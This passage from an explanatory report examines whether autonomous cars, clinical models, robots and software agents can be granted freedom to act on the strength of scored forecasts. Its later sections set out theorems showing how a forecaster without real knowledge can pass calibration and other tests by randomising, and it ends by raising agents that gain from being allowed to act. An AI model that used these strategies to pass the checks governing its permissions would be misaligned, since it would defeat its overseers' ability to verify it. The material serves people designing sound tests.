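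Waymo covered most of that distance within a few years. But even 270 million miles without a fatal crash would only lower the upper bound to 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the human average. Waymo's record is also not free of fatal crashes if every one involving its cars counts, whoever caused it. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Counting one such crash raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.8 per 100 million miles.

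Koopman makes two other points that don't depend on how fast the fleet grows. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so matching it is a modest achievement. Adding up all the miles also assumes that no software update introduces a new defect. If an update last month changed how the cars turn left, most of the 270 million miles were driven before that change.

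The total mileage is similarly weaker evidence when the cars enter a new city. Nearly all of those miles come from places where the cars already drove, so they support a prediction about Miami only as far as Miami resembles those places. They do show that Waymo has repeatedly managed such moves, and the company reports finding fewer local peculiarities with each new city. That makes the next move less worrying, but it doesn't show which peculiarities the cars will encounter.

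### Simulators that must predict the road

Since nobody can drive enough real miles beforehand, developers also test cars in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times. This helps only if the simulator correctly predicts what would happen on the road.

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. To be approved, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must have audited procedures for managing safety, show that their virtual tests are credible, and keep monitoring the cars in use. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS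 Regulations*, one of the drafting group's chairs explains that the rules depend more on these procedures, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

The forum adopted a technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws and a second text, not yet in force, that governs the approval of vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the second text on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft technical regulation, partly to consider what it might do in the United States.

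For the purposes of the requirement, a simulator is a forecaster. Given a situation *x* and the car's software, it predicts an outcome *ŷ*(*x*), such as how much space the car will leave between itself and a pedestrian. Engineers can then stage the same situation on a track, measure the true outcome *y*(*x*), and calculate the error

*e*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*) − *y*(*x*).

A credible simulator has small errors in situations that the engineers did not use to build or adjust it. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) developed one way to compare simulated driving with real driving. They turn measurements from a real drive into a simulated scenario, so that the virtual car meets the same surroundings as the real one, and then score how similarly the two cars behave.

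London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft rules set no threshold for a simulator's accuracy. The simulator's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers must document numerical estimates of its error, state its limitations and explain any discrepancies with real results. London works for a company that sells driving simulators and so benefits from the rules, but the absence of a threshold does little to help sell them.

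The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate a simulator by the "correlation of the outcome with physical tests", and forbid them from replacing the prescribed physical tests with simulation. If regulators take "correlation" literally, a simulator could pass even if it always overestimated the distance between the car and a pedestrian. Similarly, robots' simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with the real ones and still all be too high.

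The EU rules are stronger on test selection because the approval authority picks the combinations of speed, road curvature and positions of other vehicles. A manufacturer therefore can't prepare only for the cases it knows will come up. If the manufacturer also had to submit the simulator's prediction before each physical test, the authority would have something very close to a scored forecast.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes draft UN rules under which authorities judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let assessors choose test situations inside the car's domain, at its boundary or outside it, and run them in simulation. Simulation saves time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it could affect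 both the safety claim and the check on that claim.

Engineers preparing for a new city need to test the simulator as well as the car. A virtual replica of Miami may have every lane and traffic light in the right place but simulate its drivers from data recorded in Phoenix. The car could then do well in the replica but misjudge when drivers in Miami will give way. Before relying on the replica, engineers would have to compare its predictions with how people in Miami actually drive, which they can measure during the weeks when specialists drive the cars manually.

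### Failures that appeared after approval

Several serious failures came to light only after companies had permission to operate cars without a human driver. A test of forecasts would have exposed some of them but not others.

The best argument for testing a driverless car's predictions before admitting it to a new city comes from a minor crash in May 2024, when a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. Waymo explained in its recall that the software had given the pole a low damage score and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. A damage score is in effect a forecast of what would happen if the car hit an object. An assessor could have asked for the scores of a hundred common roadside objects and noticed that the pole's was far too low, without putting a car on the road.

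Driverless cars have had trouble with school buses. US law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. Austin's school district reported about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn, including some after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December.

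Suppose a child crosses the road at one in 50 school bus stops during the few seconds that matter. A car that forecasts a 2 percent chance of a child appearing is perfectly calibrated. It could pass a test of its forecasts and still drive past the bus, because the fault is in how it acts on a 2 percent risk and in its failure to obey the law. A forecast of its own behaviour would be more useful. If the assessor asked whether the car would stay stopped until the bus's stop arm folded, the car would either answer no, which would reveal the fault, or answer yes and be proved wrong in the first staged encounter. But the staged encounter would then provide most of the evidence, and it requires only a bus and a closed road.

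The worst of these failures involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. That October, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, which is often a sensible fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet.

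No plausible amount of ordinary driving would have included that sequence. A test of forecasts might have helped if someone had thought to include questions about collisions, such as where a person will be after the car hits them and whether it is then safe for the car to move. Engineers could then have run the case in simulation and found that the car moved off when it should have stayed still.

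On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo had operated for years. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first, and they sent so many requests at once that replies were slow. The stationary cars added to the congestion.

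Each car may have forecast events at its own junction well, but there was no forecast of how many cars would need help at the same time. Testing a single car would not have required one. If each of 500 cars normally asks for help once every two hours and a worker takes one minute to reply, about four workers are busy on average. If every car asks once every five minutes, the company needs 100. California's 2026 rules address this indirectly by now requiring companies to describe how they decide how many remote assistants to have available. An assessor could ask how many a company would have available under specified conditions, including a citywide power cut, and then hold a drill.

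### Forecasts that the cars already make

A driverless car constantly predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go so that it can plan a path around them. The operational data that California requires with an application include miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars, but not these predictions. A manufacturer may mention them as part of the argument in its safety case, but they would not be a separate condition for a permit.

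Checking the software's predictions could provide evidence much faster than waiting for crashes. Suppose the software expects oncoming drivers in Miami to let the car turn left 70 percent of the time in a certain situation, because they did in Phoenix, but Miami drivers do so only 55 percent of the time. After 100 such situations, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 5 percentage points, so an error of 15 points would usually be noticeable. The cars might encounter that many in a few days, long before they had driven 50,000 miles.

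Part of this test could begin while specialists are still driving manually. The software would run in shadow mode and forecast whether other drivers will change lanes, run a red light or stop for pedestrians. But other drivers respond to how the specialist drives, and may treat a more hesitant car differently. Forecasts of whether they will give way would therefore need to be tested again once the car drives itself with a specialist aboard.

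No one knows how well such scores would predict crashes. A car could forecast thousands of ordinary left turns correctly and still misjudge a utility pole. The Czech study of human drivers found no link between scores on a prediction test and past collisions. Companies with large fleets are well placed to find out, since they have stored predictions and later crash records for several cities. A regulator could use the results only if the company had handed over its predictions for a new city before the outcomes were known.

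## Staged trials of clinical systems, robots and software agents

Some hospitals score a model's predictions before anyone may act on them. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients in shadow mode, which means that clinicians can't see its forecasts. Researchers later compare the forecasts with what happened to the patients, and the hospital decides whether clinicians should see future ones. California, by contrast, issues permits for driverless cars without asking for the cars' predictions.

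### Forecasts that clinicians cannot see

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which doctors did not see the model's forecasts. Over six months in 2024, the model forecast each child's length of stay on admission, and the researchers scored its forecasts for 1,052 admissions against the actual stays. If doctors had seen a forecast of a long stay, they might have planned for one and made the forecast come true.

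A silent trial can show that a model has stopped working. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups of patients.

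Smaller drops are common. In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms for reading medical scans and found that 81 percent did worse on data from outside the place where they were developed. For 24 percent, performance fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those tests used stored scans. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a silent trial also shows whether the model's inputs arrive reliably and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts.

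Silent trials are still far from routine. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI performs after development and found only 18 that met their criteria, including silent trials. They describe the silent phase as "conceptually unsettled". Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project writing guidance for silent trials, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. US regulators do not demand comparable evidence. Of 1,357 AI medical devices they had authorised by December 2025, only 2.5 percent had links to a registered prospective trial, HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Hospitals may have run unregistered silent trials of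 other devices.

A good result in a silent trial shows that the model can forecast what happens under ordinary care, but it doesn't show what will happen once clinicians act on the forecasts. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care. If the warnings lead to earlier treatment that saves half of those 40, the model will look less accurate, because only 20 of the 100 patients will deteriorate. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) therefore makes the silent trial the third of six stages, followed by small studies with clinicians, a randomised trial, and monitoring in routine use.

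### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and counted a risk score of 6 or more as an alert.

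| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC according to Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUROC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays in which the patient had sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases that had an alert | 33% |
| Alerts for patients who had sepsis | 12% |

The chance of sepsis was therefore only 12 percent after an alert, compared with 7 percent overall. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have missed two-thirds of cases. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between the two AUROCs, so a hospital also has to define beforehand the event the model is forecasting.

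The Michigan researchers analyzed past stays, but a silent trial could have produced the same figures before a hospital switched the alerts on. The trial could have been short. With 250 sepsis cases among 3,750 stays, the 95 percent confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.04 in each direction, which is narrow enough to rule out 0.76.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

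Utah had already used a similar design for prescription renewals. Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

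All of these thresholds specify a number of cases rather than a level of accuracy. Performance may still influence what the state does, because such agreements last for a "limited, supervised period", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But a case count alone does not separate good systems from bad ones. A system that makes a serious error in 2 percent of cases would make about two such errors in its first 100 patients and reach the 101st as quickly as a system that made none.

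Even a start without serious errors would be modest evidence. By the rule of three, no serious errors in 100 patients gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the error rate, and none in 500 gives 0.6 percent. The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, an error that occurs once in 500 prescriptions will appear in the sample about once every 25 weeks.

The reviews also differ from a silent trial in two ways. A physician who approves a prescription knows what the AI chose, and may accept a choice they would not have made themselves. The physician is also judging a decision rather than a forecast. If the AI also had to state the chance that a cream would irritate a patient's skin, somebody could compare that forecast with what happened a few weeks later.

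### Robots that check the next action

A robot takes too many actions for anyone to review each one. Some robots therefore use a forecast to decide whether to take the next action alone.

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses a language model to list possible next steps and give each a probability. Like CPNav, it discards the steps that fall below a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction. The robot acts if one step remains and asks a person if several do. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot asks which bowl to use if the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, but picks up the plastic bowl if the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.05.

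These probabilities measure how likely each step is to be right, not what it will cause. KnowNo could choose the plastic bowl with high confidence without predicting whether the gripper will drop it. Its guarantee that the list includes the correct step, like CPNav's guarantee, may not hold in a new building.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the consequences of a robot's actions before the robot takes them. It uses a detector, trained on successful and failed runs, that estimates from camera images how close a run is to failure. A second network predicts what the detector's internal features will be after the robot carries out a proposed short sequence of actions, and the detector converts those predicted features into a risk score. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the forecast risk passes its threshold.

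The forecast depends on the proposed action. In one simulated test, the forecasting part alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.764, which fell to 0.665 when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task. The full system had a lower balanced accuracy in that test than FIPER (0.770 against 0.808), but it warned much earlier. On average, its first alarm came a third of the way through a failed run, compared with four-fifths for FIPER, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

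On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.804. The researchers recorded the alarms without letting them stop the robot, much as in a silent trial, so the results don't show how many failures ReAP would have prevented. ReAP was trained to give every moment of a successful run a risk score of 0, and step *t* of a failed run with *T* steps a score of *t*/(*T* − 1). A score of 0.6 may therefore mean that the robot is well into a failing run, but it doesn't mean that 60 percent of such runs fail.

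### A robot that forecasts its own success

An assessor can check a real probability more directly. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating World Action Models*, worked with robot policies that combine choosing actions with predicting how the scene will change. They added a small component that reads the policy's internal activity and estimates

*q* ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *o*, *a*),

where *o* is the current observation, *a* is the proposed sequence of actions and *Y* is 1 if the whole task succeeds. It learned only from the outcomes of earlier runs. When *q* falls below a threshold, a slower agent that uses GPT-6 Astra takes over, and the original policy resumes once *q* has recovered.

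The estimates were tested on 5,000 simulated runs. The stated probability differed from the observed success rate by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 16.4 to 27.5 for four other monitors. The component missed 13.8 percent of failures, while the best of the other monitors missed 30.9 percent.

| Who controls the simulated robot | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy alone | 39.8% | 16.8 seconds |
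| Policy, with the slower agent for 30% of the control | 74.5% | 31.4 seconds |
| Slower agent alone | 88.4% | 94.6 seconds |

Most of this gain came from choosing when to hand over control. Handing over 30 percent of the control at random moments cut failures by 16.3 percent, while handing it over when *q* was low cut them by 57.6 percent. In 150 trials on a real robot, the same method raised the success rate from 44 to 82 percent.

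These are the best results here for a forecast that controls an agent's freedom to act, but Li and colleagues measured calibration on new scenes from the same benchmark that supplied the training runs, so the calibration might not hold in a different building. They also set the threshold to keep the slower agent's share at 30 percent, rather than to reflect the harm a failure could do. A hospital would need a separate forecast for harms that don't stop the task from succeeding, such as bumping into a visitor.

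### A purchasing agent with more freedom

Software agents can now operate many kinds of business system, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) finds less evidence that anyone can verify the agents' work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows how a company could use its own records to estimate in advance how much freedom an agent should have.

They used a multinational company's purchasing log, which covers 251,734 cases, such as one order from request to payment. For each situation *s*, they calculated how often each next step *a* had followed. They measured how unpredictable the next step is by its entropy,

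*H*(*s*) = −Σ *p*(*a* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*a* | *s*).

Pal and Bhattacharya built a simulated agent from the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent passed a decision to a person if the entropy of the next step was above a limit, the situation had fewer than 50 past examples, or the sums of money were large. Otherwise, it took the most common step. Two bits of entropy correspond to a choice between four equally likely steps.

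| Entropy limit | Predicted accuracy of the agent's steps | Actual accuracy | Cases completed safely | Decisions by people per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 49.6% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 45.2% | 1.90 |

As the limit rose, the agent gained permission to act in less predictable situations, and fewer cases ended safely. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits let the agent act in another 33 common situations, many of which involved creating orders and recording invoices. These situations accounted for only 13.4 percent of decisions, but 69.1 percent of cases included at least one of them. Counting only decisions would therefore have underestimated how many orders the change would affect.

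The predicted accuracy was about 4 points too high at all three limits, but an assessor could correct this error after seeing a few months of outcomes. The safety figures are less certain because Pal and Bhattacharya counted a step as correct only if it matched what the company had done next, although another step might have been fine, and assumed that people always decide correctly. Their agent was also much simpler than a language model.

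### Qualifying an agent for one job

READY adds a pass mark to this approach. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on checking patient records, for example to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a threshold went to a human reviewer. If a share *c* of answers stands without review, and *a* of those are correct, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

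*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ,

where *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right.

The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, fixed it, and then tested it on another 375. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on *R* was at least 76 percent. Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a reviewer.

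| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either, and its estimated reliability was above 76 percent, but the evidence was too weak to confirm that its true reliability was that high.

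All of these results are based on an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90 percent, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna qualifies only if they are right at least 89 percent of the time, so slightly less accurate reviewers would disqualify it.

READY also specifies when a qualification lapses. If the company changes its target or its estimate of reviewers' accuracy, it can recalculate from the existing results. If it changes the agent, the agent's tools or the kind of case, it has to repeat the test. A hospital that relied on the published results for its own records would be skipping this repeat test.

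### Scores, places and permissions

The cases differ in whether anyone scores forecasts, whether the test takes place where the system will work, and what a good result allows.

| Case | Are forecasts scored? | Is the test local? | What does a good result unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Yes, against patients' outcomes | Yes | Clinicians may see the forecasts |
| Utah's acne pilot | No, physicians review decisions | Yes | Less review, after a set number of patients |
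| KnowNo | Yes, on past examples | Only if the examples are local | One step |
| ReAP | Yes, against failures | Same robot and tasks | Nothing yet, since alarms did not stop the robot |
| Calibrated world action models | Yes, against task success | New scenes, same benchmark | Control until confidence drops |
| Purchasing log | Yes, against the next recorded step | Yes | Action in the more predictable situations |
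| READY | Partly, since confidence only has to rank answers | Only if the cases are local | One job, with a set amount of review |

The silent trial's method of scoring forecasts comes closest to the requirement, but the model only informs people, who still decide what to do. The AI in Utah gains freedom to act, but there is no published standard for its forecasts. The robots forecast the results of their own actions, but researchers calibrated those forecasts in laboratories and simulations.

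Utah could add a scored test to its pilot without changing the stages much. For the first 100 patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and the AI could record its estimate of the chance that its choice would irritate the skin. Whether the second stage began would depend on how often the two choices seriously differed and how well the AI had forecast irritation. That stage would also start later, because some reactions take weeks to appear.

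## How a test of forecasts can be passed without knowledge

A scored test protects a hospital only if an agent that knows nothing about the building would fail it. Forecaster A knew only how often the corridor was blocked overall, and was still perfectly calibrated. In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even this rate, whatever happens, by choosing some forecasts at random.

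### How to be calibrated about anything

Suppose first that the assessor only compares the robot's average forecast with how often the corridor was blocked. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a strategy that passes this test without any information. The robot counts a blockage as 1 and a clear corridor as 0. It keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes, and forecasts 50 percent when the total is zero, 100 percent when it is negative and 0 percent when it is positive.

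| Day | Forecast | Corridor | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Blocked | −0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | Clear | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0% | Clear | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | Blocked | −0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | Blocked | −0.5 |
| 6 | 100% | Clear | +0.5 |

The total always stays between -0.5 and 0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast must be within half a percentage point of the observed frequency. Yet the forecasts are much worse than saying 50 percent every time, with a Brier score of 0.54 over these six days compared with 0.25.

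This strategy would fail a full calibration test, because the corridor was blocked on only one of the three days when the robot forecast 100 percent. No fixed rule is certain to pass that test. Somebody who knew the rule could block the corridor whenever the forecast was going to be below 50 percent and clear it otherwise, which would make every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. If the robot chose at random between two neighbouring forecasts, this person would know the probability of each but not which one the robot would choose.

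A simple recipe shows why that helps. The robot forecasts in steps of 10 points and keeps a tally for each value. Suppose that after its 40 percent forecasts there were 3 more blockages than those forecasts implied, and after its 50 percent forecasts there was 1 fewer. The robot now says 40 percent with probability ¼ and 50 percent with probability ¾. To find the expected damage to its calibration, multiply each change in a tally by the size of that tally and by the chance of that forecast:

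blocked: ¼ × 3 × 0.6 − ¾ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075

clear: −¼ × 3 × 0.4 + ¾ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075.

The result is the same either way, so nobody can do more damage by controlling the corridor, and finer steps reduce the damage. The robot can always find a suitable pair of neighbours, or a value whose tally is zero, because the tally is never negative at 0 percent and never positive at 100 percent.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, prove the result without constructing a forecasting strategy. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses outcomes to make the forecaster's calibration error large. If Nature had to announce its odds first, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded to the nearest of the values 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1, and would be well calibrated. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first in such a game when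 both sides may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that works just as well without the announcement. This strategy keeps the expected calibration error, the REL term of the Brier score, to at most 1/*k* if the number of forecasts is much larger than *k*³. With steps of 10 percentage points (*k* = 10), that means several thousand forecasts.

An assessor can make the test harder by checking calibration separately on chosen sets of days. If the corridor is clear for two days, then blocked for two, and so on, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall and on even-numbered days, but not on days that follow two clear ones, when the corridor is always blocked. Such checks stop forecaster A but only delay a strategic forecaster. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check of this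 kind that a computer could carry out.

### Tests that never fail a true expert

Other tests have the same weakness as calibration. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that it affects every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of periods and almost never fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If that forecaster passes with probability 1 − ε, an ignorant one can also pass with probability 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes.

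A one-day test that may fail a true expert at most 5 percent of the time can't fail a forecast of 50 percent on either outcome, because each outcome would occur half the time if the forecast were right. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50 percent. For longer tests, Sandroni used the same game against Nature. Whatever odds Nature announced, the forecaster could repeat them and pass as often as a true expert would, so some randomised strategy must pass as often without the announcement.

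Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The test is unlikely to fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- It fails a forecaster only on the basis of the outcomes and forecasts so far.
- The forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the assessor will choose among several tests.

An ignorant forecaster can then pass with a probability as close as it likes to the true expert's, however much data the assessor collects. The theorem still applies only to tests in which any failure shows up after some finite time. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, dropped this requirement for tests that a true expert always passes. His result covers every test that is a Borel function of the forecasts and outcomes, which includes practically any test anyone could write down. The exceptions depend on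 the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that certain sets exist without constructing them.

Keeping the test secret is only a limited safeguard, because a forecaster that knows the odds of each possible test can prepare for that mixture of tests. If it doesn't know those odds, no single strategy is safe against every test.

### Ways out and what they cost

One way to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing is to require a complete theory at the start, rather than only a forecast each day. The theory must give a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, assign to each theory a set of infinite sequences of outcomes, and the forecaster passes if the actual sequence is in that set. The theory gives the set a probability of 1, so a true expert passes.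 But the set is small in a topological sense, which differs from having a low probability, and an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail on some sequences however it randomises.

Dekel and Feinberg's proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. As a result, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test*, researchers could not always work out whether the test rejects a theory. They could not do so, for example, if a forecaster announced that every day was a fair coin toss and blockages then occurred on every day except every third one. Olszewski and Sandroni built a test with explicit formulas that avoids this problem and does not need the hypothesis.

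*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how little protection a test of forecasts can give. Whatever probabilities the assessor assigns to the possible sequences of outcomes, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that passes on almost all of them, as measured by those probabilities. The forecaster can also postpone failure for any number of periods it fixes in advance, even if it has submitted a complete theory.

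Another approach is to restrict the possible settings. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, the assessor rules out settings where the true odds are too often close to even. A forecaster passes only if its forecasts made the observed outcomes *K* times more probable than a fair coin would have. Suppose *K* is 20 and the true probability each day is either 20 or 80 percent. A forecaster who knows each day's probability will typically reach a factor of 20 after about 16 days. If the outcomes are coin tosses, no strategy has more than a 5 percent chance of reaching that factor on a given day. An ignorant forecaster therefore can't be sure of passing, but an expert who correctly forecasts 50 percent every day will fail.

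Restricting the assessor to exchangeable processes, such as repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias, helps less. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if the assessor allows every such process, an ignorant forecaster can still postpone failure for as long as it likes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for this case that nobody can be sure of passing through strategy alone, but a failure may never show up in a finite amount of data. Foster and Vohra describe a different approach, in which the forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make sharp predictions. A delivery robot could name such a date before its trial starts.

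Limits on computing may also make a test harder to pass without knowledge. Foster and Vohra report a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The test runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor such numbers to pass, which the researchers consider infeasible.

### Comparing forecasters, and comparing decisions

Assessors can also compare forecasters with each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, assessors can identify that forecaster within a fixed time by comparing how probable each one's forecasts made the actual outcomes. This method doesn't require forecasts about histories that never occurred. However, Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when none of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, all of them can still pass a comparative test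 designed to identify one who does, so beating a poor rival is little evidence of knowledge.

Comparing decisions is harder than comparing forecasts. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who each want only to look better informed. In the hospital, the robot might choose a route while a porter recommends one. The assessor sees how the robot's route turned out, but not how the porter's would have turned out unless both chose the same route.

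If both choose at the same moment, a scoring test can identify the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the test gives the decision-maker points equal to the benefit obtained if the choices match, and subtracts the same number if they don't. Suppose everyone knows that one route is worth 9 and the other 1. The robot must be unpredictable, so in equilibrium it takes the better route only one time in ten, for an average benefit of 1.8.

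Babichenko proves that, with two options, no test that adds up scores can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the benefit the decision-maker could have achieved. Tossing a coin already guarantees half. If one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in general. When one option is safe and the other risky, such a test exists if the adviser chooses first. If the decision-maker chooses first and takes the safe option, the adviser can't prove that the risk was worth taking.

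Tests that compare forecasters generally encourage accurate forecasts, as Babichenko notes, so they don't force this trade-off. That is a good reason to score an agent's predictions as well as its actions under the requirement.

### What the theorems mean for a four-week trial

These results also apply to finite tests. By Sandroni's theorem, a strategic forecaster can pass any test whose length it knows, provided that a true expert would pass the test in every possible world. A gate can avoid this problem by using a test that a true expert would fail in some possible worlds.

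Suppose the assessor requires the robot's forecasts to beat the base rate by a clear margin. If blockages are like fair coin tosses, the best possible forecaster says 50 percent and fails. This would be unfair in an examination of forecasters, but it is reasonable for deciding whether the robot may act, because knowing the odds doesn't help it avoid jams in an unpredictable corridor. No forecaster can expect a positive skill score in such a corridor, so an ignorant robot can't guarantee itself one. Foster and Vohra similarly consider proper scoring rules good for comparing forecasters but unable to validate a single one unless somebody already knows how predictable the events are.

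The strategies also rely on feedback. The one for calibration needs each outcome before the next forecast, so a robot that must submit a week's forecasts on Monday can't correct its tallies during the week. In a trial with a few hundred forecasts, a robot that has learned only the base rate, like forecaster A, is a greater concern for an assessor than one using these strategies.

### When acting is its own reward

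The forecaster in these theorems wants only to pass the test. An agent may also gain from the permission to act, for example if its developers reward it for each delivery it makes alone. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that lets an agent act when its stated confidence reaches a threshold.

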